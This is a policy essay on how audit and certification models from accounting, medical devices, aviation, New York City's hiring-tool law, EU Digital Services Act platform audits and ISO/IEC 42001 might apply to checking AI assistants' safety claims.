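The single overall opinion is the part of financial audit that transfers worst to AI systems. An auditor can judge whether accounts are fair by checking them against a long set of rules. No comparable rules define a safe assistant, so two competent assessors could study the same system and disagree in good faith about whether it is safe.

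Medical device auditors make unannounced visits and sample products, which is a useful model for AI certification. Sampling costs less for AI than for implants because an assessor needs only an ordinary account. One surprise visit in five years would be far too few for a system that may change in a week, but monthly sampling would be affordable. These checks also catch the AI equivalent of PIP's fraud, in which a provider describes one product and supplies another.

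Device certificates are also less useful as a model because they assume that the manufacturer can state what the product is for. A breast implant has one purpose, and doctors know roughly who will receive it. The harm an assistant does depends heavily on who is asking and why. Telling someone the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous could help a nurse but endanger a person in a crisis. A certifier could treat an AI system sold to hospitals for a narrow task the way a notified body treats a device. For a general assistant, the certificate could cover only a stated mix of requests.

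When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous defect in one aircraft, it can order repairs to every aircraft of the same type. Many AI products are similarly built on the same model, so a jailbreak that works on one may work on others run by different companies. If providers had to report such failures, a regulator could warn every company that uses the model and require it to test its own filters. The regulator could also restrict the worst-affected deployments until they were fixed, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX.

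Delegating certification to an AI company's own staff would be a mistake, at least for now. Boeing's engineers had detailed rules to apply, but pressure from management still affected their work. An AI company's employees would face similar pressure before a launch, and they would also have to decide what counts as harmful, because no outside body has settled it. Specialists are so scarce that assessors will probably need some help from company staff. Staff could safely do tasks that others can easily repeat, such as exporting logs or running an agreed test, while the assessors grade the results and draw the conclusion.

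The cryptographic programme's best idea is to combine accredited testers, a separate body that issues the certificate, and a public registry of exact versions. An AI registry could list hashes of the model, prompt, filter and routing rules, along with the claim and its expiry date. A hospital or insurer could then check whether the product it was about to buy was the one the laboratory had tested. Accreditation would also suit a young field reasonably well, since NIST could start with laboratories that test only one kind of claim.

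But government staff could not review every version of an AI system fast enough. At the rate Anthropic was changing Claude Code in spring 2026, a year-long queue would produce certificates for versions that no longer existed. It would suit an AI scheme better to approve plans for changes in advance, as the FDA does.

### Does the comparison with accounting mislead?

Some accountants think people are too quick to compare AI assessments with audits. A commentary in Accounting Today calls AI assurance "pre-professional and pre-standardized". It says independent verification requires an examiner from outside the company, access to the underlying records, a standard the company didn't set, and enforced consequences for a wrong opinion. AI assessments often lack several of these. The audits that Illinois will require, for example, lack an outside standard. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers.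 Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in the Chicago Tribune, complains that the profession meant to do the audit doesn't exist.

The lack of a standard is the most serious of these problems, because people trust the word "audit" based on accounting rules that have no counterpart in AI. If a company passes an audit against its own weak framework, the public may well conclude that its product is safe. Even in finance, where the rules are clear, many people believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. This misunderstanding would presumably be worse for AI.

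EU and Californian laws call for watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-generated content) that are robust or very hard to remove, as far as this is technically feasible, but no standard defines how robust a watermark must be. Nemecek and colleagues ran a small test of watermarks from Google and Meta. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of 10 original samples but only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or altering the playback speed. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 altered samples. An auditor would have no agreed threshold for judging the text and audio results inadequate. Nemecek and colleagues want benchmarks built first, because a regulator can't write a threshold into a rule until the benchmark it refers to exists.

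The usual reply is that financial auditing also began before it had standards. Brundage and colleagues trace modern auditing to the 19th century, when European investors in American railways wanted someone to check the books. A second Accounting Today commentary notes that the profession developed its standardised audit opinion only after the crash of 1929 had discredited companies' own assurances. Congress began requiring audited accounts in 1933 and 1934, but the profession's committee on accounting rules didn't publish its first bulletin until 1939.

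Failures drove much of this progress. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $10 million of warehouse stock. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, which was normal practice at the time. Within a year the profession had made physical checks of stock standard. The case closely resembles PIP, which suggests that some audit rules are written after a failure reveals what earlier auditors weren't required to check.

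The history supports starting AI audits before the standards are complete. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes building independent standard-setting and auditing together. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can meanwhile judge a company against its own policies, the law or good practice in the industry. But accounting had advantages that AI lacks. Merchants had kept double-entry books for centuries before the first modern audit, and every entry had a value in money. An auditor could ask a bank to confirm that a company's cash was there. Nobody can confirm in the same way that an assistant is safe, and there is no common unit for adding up harms as different as a rude reply, a wrong dose and help with a weapon.

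So the analogy is misleading for a general verdict that a system is safe, but much better for a specific claim about a deployment. Once the provider and assessor agree on a definition of "harmful", the 0.5% claim serves as its own standard. Broader standards could develop from many such checks if assessors publish their definitions and methods. Otherwise, each new assessor has to start again.

Auditors will also need records to examine once the standards arrive. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. A provider that logs its changes and keeps its test answers now would let a later assessor regrade those answers by a stricter definition of harm. If the provider deletes the answers, nobody will be able to find out how its 2026 system would have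 scored.

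## Results of the audits the law already requires of algorithms and platforms

New York City and the European Union began requiring software audits before anyone had agreed on standards for them. The city's law covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. AI companies also advertise certificates that they obtain voluntarily under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard.

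### New York City's hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The employer must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026).

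The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies and can keep using the tool, though it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

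The ratios normally come from real candidates, so the audit is closer to the system in use than most AI benchmarks are. However, the city's rules let a vendor pool data from several employers. Suppose ten employers each use the same tool on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 40 men at each. It selects 38 women at nine of the employers but only 20 at the tenth. All ten employers can publish the pooled ratio of 0.91, although the ratio at the tenth is 0.5.

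Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the tool's score and the CV equal weight has no duties under the law, and it doesn't have to publish or record its decision that the law doesn't apply.

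Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits (fewer than 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. An outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

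The 18 published audits may also give too favourable a picture. An employer with a bad ratio can decide that its tool falls outside the law, or stop using it. If it publishes the ratio, rejected candidates could use it in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them, so few have any reason to complain. Those who do complain may not get through, since the city's staff correctly routed only three of the 12 test calls that state auditors made.

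The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem across 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. One company could account for several of those instances, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate, and that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

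These counts don't show whether hiring tools have become fairer. The law may have led some employers to drop or fix biased tools, but they would have had no reason to announce it.

The weak results seem to come mostly from the law's design. State auditors found far more problems than the city did, which suggests that closer checking works. The city could require employers to register every tool that scores candidates, including those they consider exempt, and then inspect a random sample. It could also require each employer to report its own ratio alongside the pooled one. This would be harder for small employers, because a ratio based on a dozen candidates is mostly noise.

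### The EU's platform audits

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timeframe. A platform that rejects a recommendation must explain why.

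The first 19 audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The share of positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

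In the second round, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, even though most opinions on their individual obligations were positive. The overall opinions also aren't comparable across services. X had no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

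The results for particular obligations are more informative. These are some of KPMG's figures for the second round:

| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided, and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
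| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were toughest on the duty to notify people, where they could check whether a message arrived on time and contained the right information. Systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children's mental health, have no comparable standard. The recommendations suggest that auditors avoided hard judgements about risk, although platforms may just be worse at sending notices than at managing risks. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. Albert found at least three first-round audits in which the auditors advised a clearer policy on when to do this but did not say whether the platform should have assessed a particular feature.

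### How auditors tested recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Like an AI assistant, it gives different results to different people and changes often. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to let users change their options. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how first-round auditors checked these options on four platforms:

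- On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an effect. It didn't report how large the effect was.
- On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options existed and were easy to find. Its two reports were nearly identical.
- On TikTok, KPMG said it couldn't determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the system.

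KPMG gave the most candid answer, which led to a worse result for TikTok than for the other platforms. Solarova and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with unsupported claims of success. Platforms therefore have a reason to prefer auditors who don't mention such limits. However, the public reports leave out confidential annexes, so some auditors may have done more testing than readers can see.

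Facebook and Instagram both offered a feed without profiling, but campaigners pointed out that the choice was "non-sticky", meaning it didn't last. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY didn't mention this as a problem in its audit. EY could have discovered it by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice persist.

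EY also let Meta define the terms of the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it used Meta's definitions of "timely" and "frequently" in the DSA. For some complaints, "timely" meant 72 hours. The ban on profiling minors to target ads applies when a platform is reasonably certain of a user's age, and EY accepted the age that users had given. Meta could therefore pass by following its own reading of the law, much as a company in Illinois will be able to pass an audit against its own safety framework. But the reports made Meta's definitions public, so regulators and campaigners can now challenge them.

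EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance about "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. He thinks the auditors are abandoning the most important part of their job, since the law requires them to have the skills to audit algorithms and gives them access to the data. Their caution is understandable because nobody has set a standard for a safe recommender system. But a reader who sees a positive opinion may not notice that it excludes the system that determines what people watch.

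Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. To check the rule on ads, for example, an auditor could set up accounts for a teenager and an adult, give them the same interests, and see whether the teenager's ads follow those interests. This tests the system that users actually get, is easy to repeat after an update, and doesn't rely on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing 34% of the videos to accounts that had never posted a comment.

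When an audit uses simulated users, the length of a session or the way an account behaves can change the result, so two auditors could disagree unless they used the same procedure. A script may also miss some of the ways real teenagers behave.

### No opinion where the regulator is investigating

First-round auditors skipped many of the most important obligations. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with them. EY reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had recommended this approach.

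Holznagel sees no legal basis for auditors to withhold an opinion because the European Commission is investigating the same issue. An auditor can report its findings and note that an investigation is under way, since the auditor's opinion doesn't bind the Commission. Albert suspects that the audit firms are really worried about legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act does let auditors leave out elements they were "unable to audit" if they explain why, but EY, which audited Facebook, said the company had cooperated fully.

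X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions on obligations under investigation, and found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. In one case X said it had done a separate assessment but couldn't produce it. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on those obligations. Of the 19 services that had been through two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

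FTI and the Big Four firms worked under the same law in the same year, so auditing itself can't explain all of the difference between their reports. X may have been less compliant than the other platforms, which would explain some of it. But FTI also had to be willing to reach a conclusion, knowing that X could replace it afterwards. The Gujarat trial assigned auditors to polluting plants at random, so the plants couldn't choose their own. The EU could also assign auditors at random, and could tell them that an investigation is no reason to withhold an opinion.

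A strict auditor doesn't guarantee change, though. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the third round, FTI found Pornhub was failing to protect minors, the second such finding in two years. Pornhub has kept FTI as its auditor, so auditors don't always lose clients over a bad report. But Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but only the Commission can force Pornhub to act.

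Audits seem to have led to some improvements. According to KPMG's figures, 13% to 25% of first-round opinions on recommender systems were negative, depending on the obligation, and none were in the second round. Some platforms now describe their systems more clearly, though many still give too little detail on how much weight each factor has.

These improvements concern disclosure and user choice more than harm. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA because of its "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image may get more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*), so it doesn't contradict KPMG's figures.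 KPMG had given no opinion on TikTok's compliance with those duties in the first round. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, TikTok had named some of the problems in its own risk assessments. An auditor willing to judge those assessments could have asked much earlier what TikTok was doing about the problems.

### ChatGPT comes under the rules

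Companies were still publishing their third-round reports in December 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments, whereas a year earlier most treated it as an emerging threat. X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly describes the risk as coming from images made elsewhere. Yet the Commission is investigating whether Grok produced such images.

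None of these audits covers a general AI assistant as a service in its own right, but that will start to change with ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 it became the first AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission classed it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The first platforms published their audits about 15 months after the rules began to apply to them, so on the same timetable ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

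It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT that audit will cover. About 159 million people in the EU use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't decided. If the chat function doesn't count, the auditor could examine how ChatGPT picks and cites news sources without considering how it responds to someone in distress.

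Suppose the hypothetical provider of the 0.5% assistant came under these rules and put its claim in its risk assessment. An auditor who worked as EY did for Meta would check that the provider had a procedure for measuring harmful answers and would accept the provider's definition of "harmful", but might never send the assistant a harmful request. The DSA already gives auditors the access they would need to test the claim properly. The Commission could ask them to send fresh requests from ordinary accounts and report the rate of harmful answers, using a definition the provider didn't write.

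### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation sets its own objectives, assesses risks, and keeps records of problems and how it fixed them. An outside certifier reviews documents and interviews staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

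The standard has no pass mark for an AI system's behaviour. A certifier visiting the hypothetical provider would ask who is responsible for measuring harmful answers, whether staff followed the procedure, and what they did after a bad result. In principle, a provider whose assistant gave harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests could get the certificate if it had set its own limit at 6% and documented its reasons.

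Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. Seven months later, a routing error sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. The error doesn't mean the certificate was wrong, because Anthropic found the fault, fixed it and published an account, as a company with a working management system should. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that Claude was working properly that month would have been mistaken.

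Companies' announcements can encourage this mistake. The text of Anthropic's announcement refers to its AI management system, but the headline describes the certificate as "for responsible AI". Amazon Web Services' November 2024 announcement of its own certificate listed the services covered, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from many developers. Someone choosing a model on Bedrock could easily assume that the certifier had tested the models' answers.

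International rules for certifiers forbid companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself has been approved. These rules suit physical goods, which have packaging. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is its website, where a company can truthfully display the certificate a few lines from a safety claim.

There is little public evidence on whether certified companies' systems behave better than others'. Companies usually publish the certificate without the certifier's detailed findings, so outsiders can't see what, if anything, the company had to change. Product certification is a separate activity with its own international rules, and a certifier could apply it to AI if there were a specific claim, a test and a pass mark. A management certificate could make that work cheaper. If the certifier has already confirmed that the provider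 logs every change to its filters, the assessor testing the 0.5% claim can start with the log and spend more time on the answers.
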